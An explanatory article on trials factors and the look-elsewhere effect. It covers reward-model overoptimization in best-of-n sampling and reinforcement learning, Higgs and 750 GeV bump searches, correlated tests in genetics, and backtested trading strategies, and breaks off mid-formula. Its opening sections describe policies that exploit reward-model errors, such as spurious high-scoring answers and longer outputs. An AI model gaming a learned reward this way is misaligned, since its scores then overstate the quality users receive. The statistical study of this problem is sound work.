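# Trials factors for correcting spurious maxima when a policy optimizes a learned reward

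## Why the highest of many noisy scores is too high

A trials factor is a correction that experimenters apply when they have searched for an effect in many places and report the place where it looked strongest. The more places they search, the stronger the best result will look by chance, even if there is no effect. Particle physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect, and statisticians call it the multiple-comparisons problem. A similar problem arises in machine learning, where developers often train one model to predict how good an action is and then have another system search for the action with the highest prediction. The predictions contain errors, and the search tends to select actions whose errors are large and positive, so the highest prediction is on average too high.

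### Policies, reward models and a riddle

A policy is the rule or model that chooses an action or writes a response, such as a language model answering a riddle. A reward model is a second model that gives a response a score predicting how good it is. Developers usually train it on human comparisons between pairs of responses. The score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the gold reward, the true quality of the response, which is usually impractical to measure every time. The reward error is the proxy reward minus the gold reward.

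Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human judges by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, so they could compute both a proxy reward and a gold reward for any response. One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer "A sponge" had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Another answer, which described a tornado as a swirling cloud full of debris, had a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Choosing between them by proxy reward would select the tornado answer, which is a spurious maximum, meaning an action whose proxy reward is highest mainly because its reward error is large.

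The simplest way to search is best-of-n, which means drawing n responses from a fixed policy and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward. In the riddle experiment the sponge won at n = 10, and the tornado won at n = 100 and was still winning at n = 1,000. (At n = 30,000 an answer about potholes won, with a gold reward of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Single prompts are erratic, as Gao and colleagues point out, and a gold reward model is still only a model.)

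Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. This cycle repeats many times. If the reward model has learned to give longer answers higher scores, the policy's answers will gradually get longer. Gao and colleagues had seen optimized policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better. Either method, pushed far enough, can reach overoptimization, where further optimizing the proxy reward lowers the gold reward.

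### Many tests at one threshold

Suppose a test gives a false alarm with probability p when there is nothing to find, and an experimenter runs n such tests. The chance of at least one false alarm is at most np, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate probabilities. This is the Bonferroni bound, and it holds whether or not the tests are independent. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5 per cent, the experimenter can therefore run each test at 5/n per cent.

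If the tests are independent there is an exact formula. All n tests stay silent with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The chance of at least one false positive in n independent tests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 20 tests at p = 0.05 this is 0.64, while the Bonferroni bound is 1, which is uninformative. At small p the two nearly agree. SAS's *Extreme values* (2019) applies the formula to the chance that a sample of standard normal draws (mean 0, standard deviation 1) contains a value above 4. For a single draw the chance is about 0.00003. For 1,000 draws the formula gives 0.0312 and the bound is 0.0317. For 10,000 draws they are 0.271 and 0.317.

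In physics, the local p-value is the chance, if there is no real effect, of an excess at least this large at one fixed place. The global p-value is the chance of such an excess anywhere in the range searched, and the trials factor is the global p-value divided by the local one. With 10,000 independent draws and a threshold of 4, the trials factor is about 8,570. It is less than 10,000 because some sets of 10,000 draws contain more than one value above 4, and each set counts only once. If the 10,000 tests were all copies of one test, the trials factor would be 1. The number of tests alone therefore doesn't determine the trials factor, even in this simple setting.

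### The highest of n normal draws

A p-value measures how often noise reaches a given height. Someone who optimizes a reward model also needs to know the expected maximum of the noise, which is how high it will typically reach.

If F(y) is the chance that one draw is at most y, the same multiplication gives F(y)^n as the chance that all n independent draws are at most y. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) uses this in a short proof that the best of several noisy scores is biased upward, whatever the shape of the noise. F(y)^n is smaller than F(y) wherever F(y) lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the maximum is higher on average than a single draw whenever n is 2 or more and the scores vary.

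The size of the bias depends on the distribution of the maximum, F(y)^n. Differentiating F(y)^n gives the density of the maximum, and averaging y over that density gives its expected value, written m(n) here for standard normal draws. m(n) appears to have no closed formula for general n. *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls in a Bin* (Michelen, 2019) lists exact values for n up to 5, starting with 1/√π, or 0.56, for n = 2. For larger n, people integrate numerically. The lookup table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 1.54 for n = 10 and 2.51 for n = 100. *Distribution of the maximum of random variables* (Grossmann, 2022) gives 3.24 for n = 1,000, with 95 per cent of maxima between 2.68 and 4.05.

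Textbooks often replace m(n) with √(2 ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm, but this is an upper bound. For any t > 0, exp(t × expected maximum) is at most the expected value of exp(t × maximum), which is at most the sum of the n expected values of exp(t × draw), or n exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the expected maximum is at most ln(n)/t + t/2, which is smallest at t = √(2 ln n), where it equals √(2 ln n). The bound is a poor estimate of m(n) at any n that people use in practice. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, compared it with m(n) and urged statisticians not to use it unless n is "fantastically large". They replaced it with the point that a normal draw exceeds with probability 0.561/n (the constant is e raised to minus Euler's constant), which is accurate to within a few hundredths from n = 50 upwards.

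| n | Expected maximum m(n) | √(2 ln n) | Replacement by DasGupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 1.59 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 2.54 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 3.26 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 3.86 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 4.87 |

The expected maximum grows slowly with the number of draws. Going from 1,000 draws to a million adds 1.62 standard deviations, about as much as going from one draw to eleven. The growth is slow because the tail of the normal distribution (the part far from the centre) thins out very fast.

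### How much of the winning score is error

Suppose each of n responses has a gold reward and an independent, normally distributed reward error with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. The overestimate is the expected reward error of the highest-scoring response.

In the first case, all the responses are equally good. Their proxy rewards differ only by their errors, so the response with the largest error wins, even though it is no better than the others. Its score exceeds the average entirely because of error, and the overestimate is τ × m(n), which is 3.24 when τ = 1 and n = 1,000.

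Suppose instead that the gold rewards also vary, normally, with standard deviation σ. The proxy rewards then have standard deviation √(σ² + τ²), and the winning proxy reward exceeds the average by √(σ² + τ²) × m(n) in expectation. To divide this excess, note that the selection uses only the proxy rewards. Once a response's proxy reward is known, the fact that it won carries no further information about how its score splits into reward and error. For normal variables the split is in proportion to the variances. A share σ²/(σ² + τ²) of the excess is gold reward and a share τ²/(σ² + τ²) is error. Gao and colleagues prove this identity in an appendix. The overestimate is therefore

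τ² / √(σ² + τ²) × m(n).

When true quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1 (σ = τ = 1) and there are n = 1,000 responses, the winning proxy reward is on average 1.414 × 3.24 = 4.58 above the mean. Half of that, 2.29, is real quality and half is error. The largest error among the 1,000 responses is 3.24 on average, but it usually belongs to a response of ordinary quality that did not win. Someone who assumes that all the responses are equally good, and so subtracts 3.24 from the winner's score, estimates the winner's true quality at 1.34 above the mean on average, when it is actually 2.29. This mistake grows as the real differences between responses grow. At σ = 3 and τ = 1, the winner's score is only 1.02 too high on average, less than a third of the 3.24 subtracted.

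A p-value correction does not supply the missing number either. Under the hypothesis that the responses are all equally good, with errors of standard deviation 1, a score of 4.58 has a local p-value of about 0.0000023 and, over 1,000 responses, a global p-value of about 0.0023. An experimenter would rightly reject the hypothesis, since the responses do differ, but half of the winner's excess would still be error. Significance tests were designed to detect whether a real difference exists, and a policy optimizing a reward model mostly works where one does.

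The formula has long been known under several names, including the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse, and a recent test on language models supports it. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied systems in which a Qwen model writes four new versions of its own instructions, scores them on a small set of test items and keeps the best. They also scored the candidates on 600 further items to approximate the true effects. With 16 test items, the winner's real advantage over the average candidate was between 1 and 51 per cent of its measured advantage, depending on the setting. The formula that assumes normally distributed effects predicted this ratio with a mean absolute error of 0.064 across nine settings and several test-set sizes. It overestimated the ratio where a few rewrites were catastrophically bad, and using the actual distribution of the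 effects cut the error to 0.034.

Hu and Tang could also estimate the real share using only data from inside the loop. The noise in a score comes from the small number of test items, so they could calculate its variance from the item-by-item results and treat the remaining spread among the candidates as real. Multiplying the winners' measured advantages by that share brought their average within 0.6 percentage points of the value on the further items, compared with 5.0 points without shrinking. This method doesn't carry over to a reward model, because scoring the same response again normally returns the same number, including the error. Estimating the variance of the errors therefore requires comparing some proxy rewards with gold rewards.

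When every response has the same error variance, shrinking pulls all the proxy rewards towards the mean by the same factor. This improves the forecast of how good the winner will be, but it leaves the order unchanged, so the same response wins. Whether that is good enough depends on what the forecast is for. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates three aims that a decision-maker facing the winner's curse might have, and finds that the best correction differs between them.

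Under the normal model, the gold reward is always a fixed share of the excess proxy reward, so more search always increases the gold reward, though by less than it increases the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. But they saw gold rewards rise and then fall, which independent normal errors alone cannot explain.

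### Measuring the search in nats

Reinforcement learning has no explicit number of trials as best-of-n does, so researchers who want to compare the two need a measure of optimization that applies to both. They usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimized policy has moved from the base policy it started from. It is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the optimized policy and its probability under the base policy, averaged over responses that the optimized policy writes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An unchanged policy has a KL divergence of 0.

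For best-of-n there is a formula that does not depend on the rewards at all:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the base policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which can be derived from ranks. A response's rank u is the fraction of the base policy's responses that score below it. For a response drawn from the base policy, u is uniformly distributed, with density 1. For the best of n, u has density n u^(n−1), which is therefore also the ratio of the two densities. The KL divergence is the average of this ratio's logarithm, log n + (n − 1) log u, over best-of-n responses. The average of log u is −1/n, which gives the formula. The divergence is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000, the largest search that Gao and colleagues ran. Since m(n) grows roughly like the square root of log n, the overestimate in the normal case grows roughly like the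 square root of the KL divergence.

The argument relies on ranks varying continuously, which means that no single response has an appreciable probability. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general the formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. At best, best-of-n always returns the better output, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. They also showed that the formula is off by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. For long answers, δ is tiny and the formula is close to exact. At n = 60,000, though, this bound guarantees an error under 0.01 nats only if δ is below about one in 700 billion, and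 a two-word answer to a riddle may well be more probable than that. The gap becomes large once n is big enough for the best response to appear many times among the samples.

### When the trials are not separate

The argument so far treats the errors as independent draws, but a reward model's errors are not independent. Two answers that both mention tornadoes will share much of the model's error about tornadoes. The upper bound √(2 ln n) still holds, because its proof adds up expected values and never uses independence, as Nobel notes in *Gaussian Extreme Values* (2023). *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) adds that among normal variables of equal variance, independent ones are asymptotically the worst case. Correlation can therefore bring the overestimate well below the independent figure. A natural way to describe the result is by an effective number of trials, which is the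 number of independent draws whose maximum would behave like the maximum of the actual search.

The number of independent draws that correlated scores behave like depends on which property of the maximum is being matched. Suppose 1,000 responses are equally good, and their reward errors have standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. Such errors can be the sum of a component shared by all the responses and a separate component for each response, with half the variance in each. The shared component shifts every score equally and averages to zero, so it affects neither which response wins nor the expected overestimate. The separate components give an expected overestimate of 3.24/√2 = 2.29, which is the expected maximum of about 56 independent draws. But the chance that at least one error exceeds 4 is about 0.012, which would take about 380 independent draws to match.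 That number is larger because the shared component is occasionally large enough to move all 1,000 responses towards the threshold at once.

Counting actions does not work when they form a continuous range. A robot arm that can stop at any angle between 0 and 90 degrees has infinitely many actions, so the Bonferroni bound is infinite before it is capped at 1. But a reward model that overrates 30 degrees will overrate 30.01 degrees by almost the same amount, so the two are not separate trials. The correction has to replace n with a measure of how many substantially different errors the range contains, which depends on how quickly the reward error varies with the action and on the height of the maximum in question.

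## Searching for a new particle at an unknown mass

Particle physicists face the continuous version of this problem whenever they look for a particle of unknown mass. A heavy particle made in a collider usually decays at once, for example into two photons, and physicists can calculate its mass from the photons' energies and directions. They do this for every collision that yields two photons and plot the number of collisions at each mass. Ordinary processes produce a smoothly falling curve, called the background. A new particle would add a bump at its mass, typically about as wide as the detector's measurement error.

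The counts fluctuate, so the background alone also produces bumps. Physicists state the size of an excess in standard deviations, or sigma. The local p-value is the chance that the background alone produces an excess at least that large at a single mass chosen in advance. It is 0.00135 for a 3-sigma excess and 0.00000029 for a 5-sigma excess. In the search for the Higgs boson, physicists using the ATLAS detector at the Large Hadron Collider looked at masses from 110 to 600 GeV (a proton has a mass of just under 1 GeV). They would have been as interested in a bump at 300 GeV as in the one they found near 126 GeV, so the relevant chance is that of the background producing a bump at least that large anywhere in the range.

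Physicists began demanding 5 sigma as a rough allowance for the many places they look for bumps. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) traces the practice to a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld. He estimated that the field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year, enough for several 4-sigma flukes and hundreds of 3-sigma ones. The paper also retells a story about a program that hid a physicist's real histogram among a hundred simulated from a smooth curve. The program's first user picked out two of the simulated histograms as significant and dismissed the rest, including the real one.

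### Counting upcrossings

The direct way to estimate a global p-value is to simulate the experiment many times with no new particle and find the fraction of simulations whose largest excess is at least as high as the observed one. This works, but at 5 sigma it takes about ten million simulations. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, showed how to estimate the p-value with about a hundred.

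At each mass m, the physicist fits the data twice, once with the background alone and once with a bump added at m. The test statistic q(m) is twice the logarithm of the ratio of the second likelihood to the first, so it is large where a bump improves the fit much. If there is no particle and the sample is large, q(m) at any fixed mass has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of the square of a standard normal variable. The square root of q(m) is then the local significance in sigma, so 5 sigma corresponds to q = 25. q(m) rises and falls as m varies across the search range, and the search reports its highest point.

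The next step uses a bound that the statistician R. B. Davies published in 1977 and extended in 1987. If the curve exceeds a level c anywhere, then either it is already above c at the left end of the range or it rises through c at some later point. Such a rise is an upcrossing. The chance of at least one upcrossing cannot be greater than the expected number of upcrossings, so

global p-value ≤ local p-value + expected number of upcrossings of c.

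This is the Bonferroni argument with upcrossings in place of tests. It works for a continuous range because a smooth curve has only finitely many upcrossings. At high levels the bound is nearly exact, because two upcrossings then very rarely occur in the same experiment.

But high upcrossings are also too rare to count in a small set of simulations. Gross and Vitells get round this by counting at a low level c₀ and scaling the result:

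expected upcrossings of c = expected upcrossings of c₀ × e^(−(c − c₀)/2).

The scaling works because q(m) is the square of a curve whose values are normally distributed with constant variance. For such a curve, the height at any given mass is independent of the slope. The rate of upcrossings is therefore a product of two factors: how often the curve is near the level, and how steeply it rises on average. The first factor follows from the normal distribution and is the same in every experiment. The second differs between experiments but not between levels, so one measurement at a low level is enough. (If the covariance of the curve is known, the count can also come from a formula, as *Gaussian Process-based calculation of look-elsewhere trials factor* (2022) points out.)

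Gross and Vitells tried the method on a toy model with masses from 0 to 120, a smooth background, and a bump that gets wider as the mass increases. They chose c₀ = 0.5, low enough for a typical simulation to contain several upcrossings but high enough for the numerical grid to resolve them. In 100 simulations without a signal, they counted an average of 4.34 ± 0.11 upcrossings.

For a 5-sigma excess, the expected number of upcrossings of level 25 is 4.34 × e^(−12.25), or 0.0000208. Adding the local p-value of 0.00000057 gives a global p-value of 0.0000213. This is about 37 times the local p-value, so the trials factor is about 37 and the global significance is about 4.25 sigma. The local p-value here is twice the figure given earlier because q(m) in this model responds to deficits as well as excesses. Counting only excesses would halve both the local and global p-values.

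Gross and Vitells compared the bound with about a million further simulations and found excellent agreement at high levels. The formula gives only about 21 simulations in the million above level 25 (5 sigma), so the comparison there is uncertain by about a fifth.

### Why the trials factor exceeds the number of regions

Gross and Vitells also express their result as an effective number of independent search regions, which is 5.58 in the toy model (4.34 × e^0.25, up to rounding). The trials factor is much larger, at 37, because within each region the search moves the bump to the mass where the local fluctuation looks largest, rather than testing one fixed mass. At high levels, this has the same effect as adding a second squared normal variable to q. The sum of two such squares exceeds 25 about 6.5 times as often as one square does, so the 5.58 regions count as about 36 trials, and the left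 end of the range adds one more.

At 3 sigma the corresponding ratio is only 4.1, so the trials factor is smaller. For large significances Gross and Vitells give the approximation

trials factor ≈ 1 + √(π/2) × (number of regions) × (local significance),

which for 5.58 regions at 5 sigma is 1 + 1.253 × 5.58 × 5, or 36.

| Local significance | Trials factor from the bound | From the approximation | Global significance |
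|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 24 | 22 | 1.8 sigma |
| 4 sigma | 31 | 29 | 3.1 sigma |
| 5 sigma | 37 | 36 | 4.25 sigma |

The toy search's effective number of trials therefore depends on the significance of the peak. With the same data, range and detector, the search behaves like 24 independent tests for 3-sigma peaks and like 37 for 5-sigma peaks.

The trials factor grew in the same way in the Higgs search. In early 2012 the ATLAS Collaboration reported, in *Combined search for the Standard Model Higgs boson* (2012), a local excess of 3.5 sigma near 126 GeV and a 1.4 per cent chance of such an excess anywhere between 110 and 600 GeV. The trials factor was about 60. A few months later the discovery paper, *Observation of a new particle* (2012), gave 5.9 sigma locally and 5.1 globally over the same range, which Grosso and colleagues convert to a trials factor of about 100. Linear growth with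 local significance would raise the factor from 60 to 101. The agreement is partly luck, because the significances are rounded and any factor between about 50 and 165 would fit the discovery paper's figures.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Hypothesis Testing*, put the ATLAS factor at only about 26, using a convention that evaluates it at 3 sigma. This convention explains only part of the gap, since scaling the early 2012 result down to 3 sigma gives about 52. Trials factors are hard to compare without their significance levels.

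The trials factor also depends on the mass range searched, but not in proportion to its width. Over 110 to 150 GeV, the global significance in the discovery paper is 5.3 sigma, which implies a trials factor of about 32. This range is one-twelfth as wide as the full range, but its trials factor is about a third as large. Detectors usually measure high masses less precisely, so the upper part of the full range contains relatively few distinguishable masses.

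In 2015 ATLAS saw another excess, this time at 750 GeV. *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (2016) reports a significance of up to 3.9 sigma locally but only 2.1 globally, which implies a trials factor of about 370. The search had varied the width of the bump as well as its mass. A global significance of 2.1 sigma corresponds to a probability of about 1.8 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent of the early Higgs excess. The Higgs excess grew with new data and turned out to be a particle. The 750 GeV excess was noise, and *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* (2016) reports that the 2016 data showed nothing noticeable at that mass. According to that review, looking only at 750 GeV in the new data removes the trials factor.

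### The trials factor as a ratio of volumes

Bayer and Seljak (2020), in *The look-elsewhere effect from a unified Bayesian and frequentist perspective*, derive a trials factor without any simulations. Their argument starts from how a Bayesian would compare "there is a particle at some mass in this range" with "there is no particle". Before seeing the data, the Bayesian spreads probability evenly over the range; this is the prior. The data then concentrate the probability in a narrow peak around the best-fitting mass, called the posterior. To score the first hypothesis, the Bayesian averages the likelihood over the whole prior range. Most of the range fits badly, so the average is roughly the likelihood at the peak multiplied by the fraction of the range that the peak occupies. A wide range therefore carries a penalty, and Bayer and Seljak identify the trials factor with the inverse of that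 fraction:

trials factor ≈ prior volume / posterior volume.

For a single unknown mass this is the length of the range divided by √(2π) × s, where s is the uncertainty of the fitted mass, which one can read from the curvature of q(m) at its peak. A range of 100 units and an uncertainty of 1 unit give a trials factor of about 40. To turn this into a global p-value, Bayer and Seljak cut the range into many small pieces, treat them as independent, and apply the formula for independent tests. As the pieces shrink, the result approaches

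global p-value = 1 − exp(−trials factor × local p-value).

This derivation gives a more intuitive reason why the trials factor grows with significance. A stronger excess determines the mass more precisely, with an uncertainty inversely proportional to the local significance. More peak widths then fit into the same mass range, so the trials factor grows linearly, as in the Gross and Vitells approximation.

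Bayer and Seljak checked the formula on 100,000 simulated datasets without a signal. They varied the length of the range from 10 to 1,000, the width of the bump from 0.1 to 1, and the number of unknown coordinates up to three. The distribution of the highest peak changed greatly from case to case, but the corrected p-values stayed close to the prediction. They also applied the formula to Planck satellite data, where a search for oscillations left over from the early universe had produced an excess of nearly 4 sigma. The correction reduced the excess to 1.3 sigma, and in a later data release the p-value was about 1.

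Grosso and colleagues compared the approaches on one simulated search, with a range of 10, a bump width of 0.2 and a scan over 350 masses. At q = 10, or about 3.2 sigma, direct counting over 300,000 simulations gave a trials factor of 50.2. Davies's bound gave 50.8 with upcrossings counted at that level and 52.1 when extrapolated from level 0.5. The volume ratio averaged 52.2 but varied by about 10 between datasets, because it relies on the curvature of a single peak. A variation of that size changes the global significance by less than 0.1 sigma at the discovery level. A Bonferroni correction for the 350 tests would have used a trials factor of 350.

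None of these corrections helps to find the right peak. In one dataset that Bayer and Seljak simulated with a real signal, q reached about 10 at the true position and about 14 at a spurious maximum elsewhere. When all the peaks have the same width, the correction subtracts the same penalty from each, so the wrong peak remains the highest. Bayer and Seljak found that, at an equal rate of false alarms, the corrected statistic detected real signals about as often as the uncorrected one. Shrinking proxy rewards by a common factor likewise doesn't change which one is highest.

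### When a simpler correction is enough

Gross and Vitells's method still takes more computing than a plain Bonferroni correction, which takes almost none. *On methods for correcting for the look-elsewhere effect* (Algeri, van Dyk and colleagues, 2016) compares these two methods and a 2005 method by Pilla and colleagues that replaces the simulations with a geometric calculation. One test used a simulated observation by the Fermi space telescope, with an average of 64 signal photons among about 2,400 background photons. The signal photons come from dark-matter particles annihilating one another and all have the same energy, so they appear as a bump in the energy spectrum.

 

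The largest of 80 tests across the spectrum had a local significance of 5.92 sigma. The Bonferroni correction reduced this to 5.15 sigma, Gross and Vitells's method to 5.19, and the geometric method to 5.53. The trials factor was 80 for Bonferroni and about 65 for Gross and Vitells's method, a difference that hardly matters at this level.

The geometric method's higher figure is less of an advantage than it appears, because the method raised more false alarms than its nominal rate allowed in Algeri and colleagues' simulations with between 10 and 500 events. The excess shrank as the samples grew. Gross and Vitells's method stayed at or below the nominal rate throughout. The geometric method may still be the practical choice for large samples with several unknowns, where repeated simulation takes too much computation.

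When the signal is weaker, Bonferroni can miss more real signals than Gross and Vitells's method. Algeri and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets with 2,000 background events each, and another 100,000 with 30 signal events added. They tested them all at 3 sigma, which is meant to give a false alarm in 0.135 per cent of signal-free datasets. Without a correction, the rate was 3.0 per cent, about 22 times higher. Bonferroni cut it to 0.04 per cent and detected 45 per cent of the real signals. Gross and Vitells's method had a false alarm rate of 0.09 per cent and detected 53 per cent. Algeri and colleagues therefore recommend trying Bonferroni first and running the longer Gross and Vitells calculation only when the local p-value passes the threshold and the Bonferroni-corrected one does not. That happened in 2.9 per cent of the signal-free datasets.

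### What the physicists know in advance

These methods work as well as they do because physicists know a good deal about the noise before they search. They can simulate an experiment with no new particle, using a background curve fitted to the data or calculated from established theory. Every upcrossing in such a simulation is noise, so they can count upcrossings without first deciding which peaks are real. Grosso and colleagues stress that the p-value is only as reliable as the background model.

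They also know how smooth the curve q(m) is. Masses closer together than the width of the bump use nearly the same events, so they give nearly the same test results. If the scan uses only widely spaced masses, the results are effectively independent. In the example by Grosso and colleagues, extrapolating from level 0.5 to level 10 in such a scan overestimates the trials factor about twofold. The width is that of the bump the physicist fits, so two teams scanning the same data over the same range will get different trials factors if one looks for narrow bumps and the other for broad ones. For narrow bumps, the factor is about 0.93 times the ratio of range to width at 3 sigma and 1.5 times that ratio at 5 sigma.

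Physicists have to fix the mass range before they look at the data. The lectures *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) emphasize that an exact correction requires a statement of where else one looked. Sometimes no such statement exists. In 2021 a group of physicists claimed evidence for a particle near 151 GeV, having multiplied their local p-value by a trials factor of 5. A reply, *Comment on "Accumulating Evidence for the Associate Production of a Neutral Scalar"* (2021), recalculated the local significance as 4.1 sigma, which a trials factor of about 12 reduced to a global significance of 3.5 sigma. This factor covered only the range of masses. The critics did not know the original analysis plan, so they could not correct for other datasets and tests the group might have chosen had the data come out differently.

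Finally, physicists know the distribution of q(m) at each fixed mass. With enough events, it is chi-squared whatever the shape of the background. Gross and Vitells can therefore count upcrossings at 0.7 sigma and extrapolate to 5 sigma, a level that none of their 100 simulations was likely to reach. If the true distribution had a heavier tail, the count at 0.7 sigma could be the same, but the extrapolated p-value would be far too small. Test statistics from trained neural networks generally lack a known distribution, and Grosso and colleagues see no comparable shortcut for them yet.

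## Correlated tests in genetics and in trading strategies

Geneticists and financial analysts also search among correlated possibilities, but they test a finite list rather than a continuous range. They can therefore measure the correlation between each pair of tests and use these correlations to correct the best result.

A typical genetic study of a disease tests about a million single-nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), which are places in the genome where people's DNA often differs by a single letter. Each test checks whether people with the disease carry a particular letter more often than people without it. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so the letters at neighbouring SNPs tend to be correlated and their tests give similar results. A Bonferroni correction that counts every SNP as a separate test is therefore stricter than necessary and can miss real associations.

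### Effective tests from eigenvalues

One remedy is to calculate an effective number of tests from the matrix of correlations between SNPs. Any k correlated variables can be rewritten as k uncorrelated combinations. The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix are the variances of these combinations, and they always add up to k. If the tests are independent, every eigenvalue is 1. If the tests are all copies of one test, a single eigenvalue equals k and the rest are 0.

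In 2004 Dale Nyholt, building on earlier work by James Cheverud, proposed placing a matrix between these extremes by the variance of its eigenvalues, which is 0 for independent tests and k for copies:

effective number = 1 + (k − 1) × (1 − variance of eigenvalues / k).

Nyholt's method compares the variance of the eigenvalues with its theoretical maximum, according to *matSpD local version*, QUT's page for the software. Li and Ji's 2005 formula instead counts the fractional part of each eigenvalue, plus 1 if the eigenvalue is at least 1. An eigenvalue of 3, which three copies of the same test would produce, therefore counts as one test, and an eigenvalue of 0.4 counts as 0.4 of a test.

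The formulas agree at the two extremes but can differ considerably in between. Cinar and Viechtbauer (2022), in *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium*, applied them to a gene with 23 SNPs from a study of depression in adolescents. Nyholt's formula gave 20 effective tests, Li and Ji's gave 15, and two others gave 18 and 13. The gene's corrected p-value was 0.060 with Nyholt's count and 0.045 with Li and Ji's, so only the second was significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

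Cinar and Viechtbauer then simulated studies of 30,910 genes in which no gene affected the disease. With Li and Ji's count, the Bonferroni correction's false-alarm rate averaged the intended 5 per cent but was well above that for some genes. *Estimating Genome-Wide Significance for Whole-Genome Sequencing Studies* likewise found that Li and Ji's count agreed well with simulations.

### Shuffling the labels

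Westfall and Young's permutation method finds the distribution of the best result without counting independent tests. The geneticist shuffles the labels "patient" and "healthy" among the people in the study but leaves each person's DNA unchanged. This breaks any link between DNA and disease but preserves the correlations between SNPs. The geneticist then repeats all the tests, records the smallest p-value, and shuffles again. The corrected p-value is the fraction of shuffles whose smallest p-value is at least as small as the one from the unshuffled data.

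*Multiple Tests for Genetic Effects in Association Studies* (Westfall, Zaykin and Young, 2002) gives an example that tests three places in the genome in five patients and five healthy people. The smallest p-value is 0.1667. Of the 252 ways to label five of the ten people as patients, 54 produce a p-value of 0.1667 or less in at least one of the three places. The corrected p-value is therefore 54/252, or 0.214, whereas Bonferroni would give 0.5.

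The example is small enough to find the source of the difference by counting. The first place produces such a p-value in 42 of the 252 arrangements. With so few people, the second and third places each do so in only 12. The third place's 12 are all among the first place's 42, because the four people who lack the variant at the third place include all three who lack it at the first. The third place adds no false alarms and the second adds 12, so the total is 42 + 12 = 54.

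Permutation can also check the eigenvalue formulas. *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans* (Dudbridge and Gusnanto, 2008) took about 359,000 SNPs from 2,989 British people and randomly labelled half of the people as patients, 10,000 times. The smallest p-values behaved like those of 227,838 independent tests at the 5 per cent level. An eigenvalue formula that geneticists use to detect ancestry groups gave only 33,279. A Bonferroni correction based on the lower number would raise the chance of a false alarm from 5 per cent to nearly 30 per cent.

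In Dudbridge and Gusnanto's data, a single effective number of tests described the whole distribution of smallest p-values quite well. They had expected some discrepancy, since the effective number depends on the significance threshold and the type of analysis. The fit was probably good because correlations between SNPs are mostly local. A component shared by every test has a very different effect from local correlations.

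### A hundred equally correlated scores

Suppose 100 normal scores have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. Their correlation matrix has one eigenvalue of 50.5 and 99 eigenvalues of 0.5, so the variance of the eigenvalues is 25. Nyholt's formula gives 1 + 99 × 0.75, or about 75 effective tests. Li and Ji's formula gives 51.

Neither number predicts the expected maximum. As with the 1,000 correlated reward errors earlier, each score is the sum of a shared part and a separate part, each with variance 0.5. The shared part doesn't change which score is highest or the expected maximum. The separate parts have a standard deviation of 0.707, so the highest of them averages 0.707 × 2.51 = 1.77, which is also the expected maximum of 16 independent draws with standard deviation 1.

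The answer is different for someone who wants to limit false alarms. The chance that at least one of the 100 scores exceeds 3.05 is 5 per cent, the same as for about 44 independent scores. At higher thresholds, the equivalent number of independent scores rises towards 100, because two scores rarely exceed a high threshold together.

For a search that keeps the highest score, it is simpler to leave the number of trials at 100 and reduce the standard deviation to 0.707. The same standard deviation works for a list of any length, while the effective number of trials rises from 16 for 100 scores to 56 for 1,000.

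The sign of a correlation also matters. Nyholt's software uses absolute values, which is reasonable in genetics because a SNP that lowers the risk of disease is as interesting as one that raises it. But a policy is optimized only for high scores. If two standard normal scores always have equal size and opposite signs, the higher one is always positive and averages 0.80, compared with 0.56 if the scores were independent. Nyholt's software would count the opposed pair as one test, which has an expected maximum of 0.

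### The best of many worthless strategies

Financial analysts backtest a trading strategy by calculating how it would have performed on past prices. They usually measure performance by the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the standard deviation of the returns. An analyst who backtests hundreds of strategies will find one with a high Sharpe ratio even if none has a real advantage.

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed comparing the winner with the best result to expect from N worthless strategies. If their measured Sharpe ratios are independent and normal with variance V, the expected maximum is approximately

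SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))].

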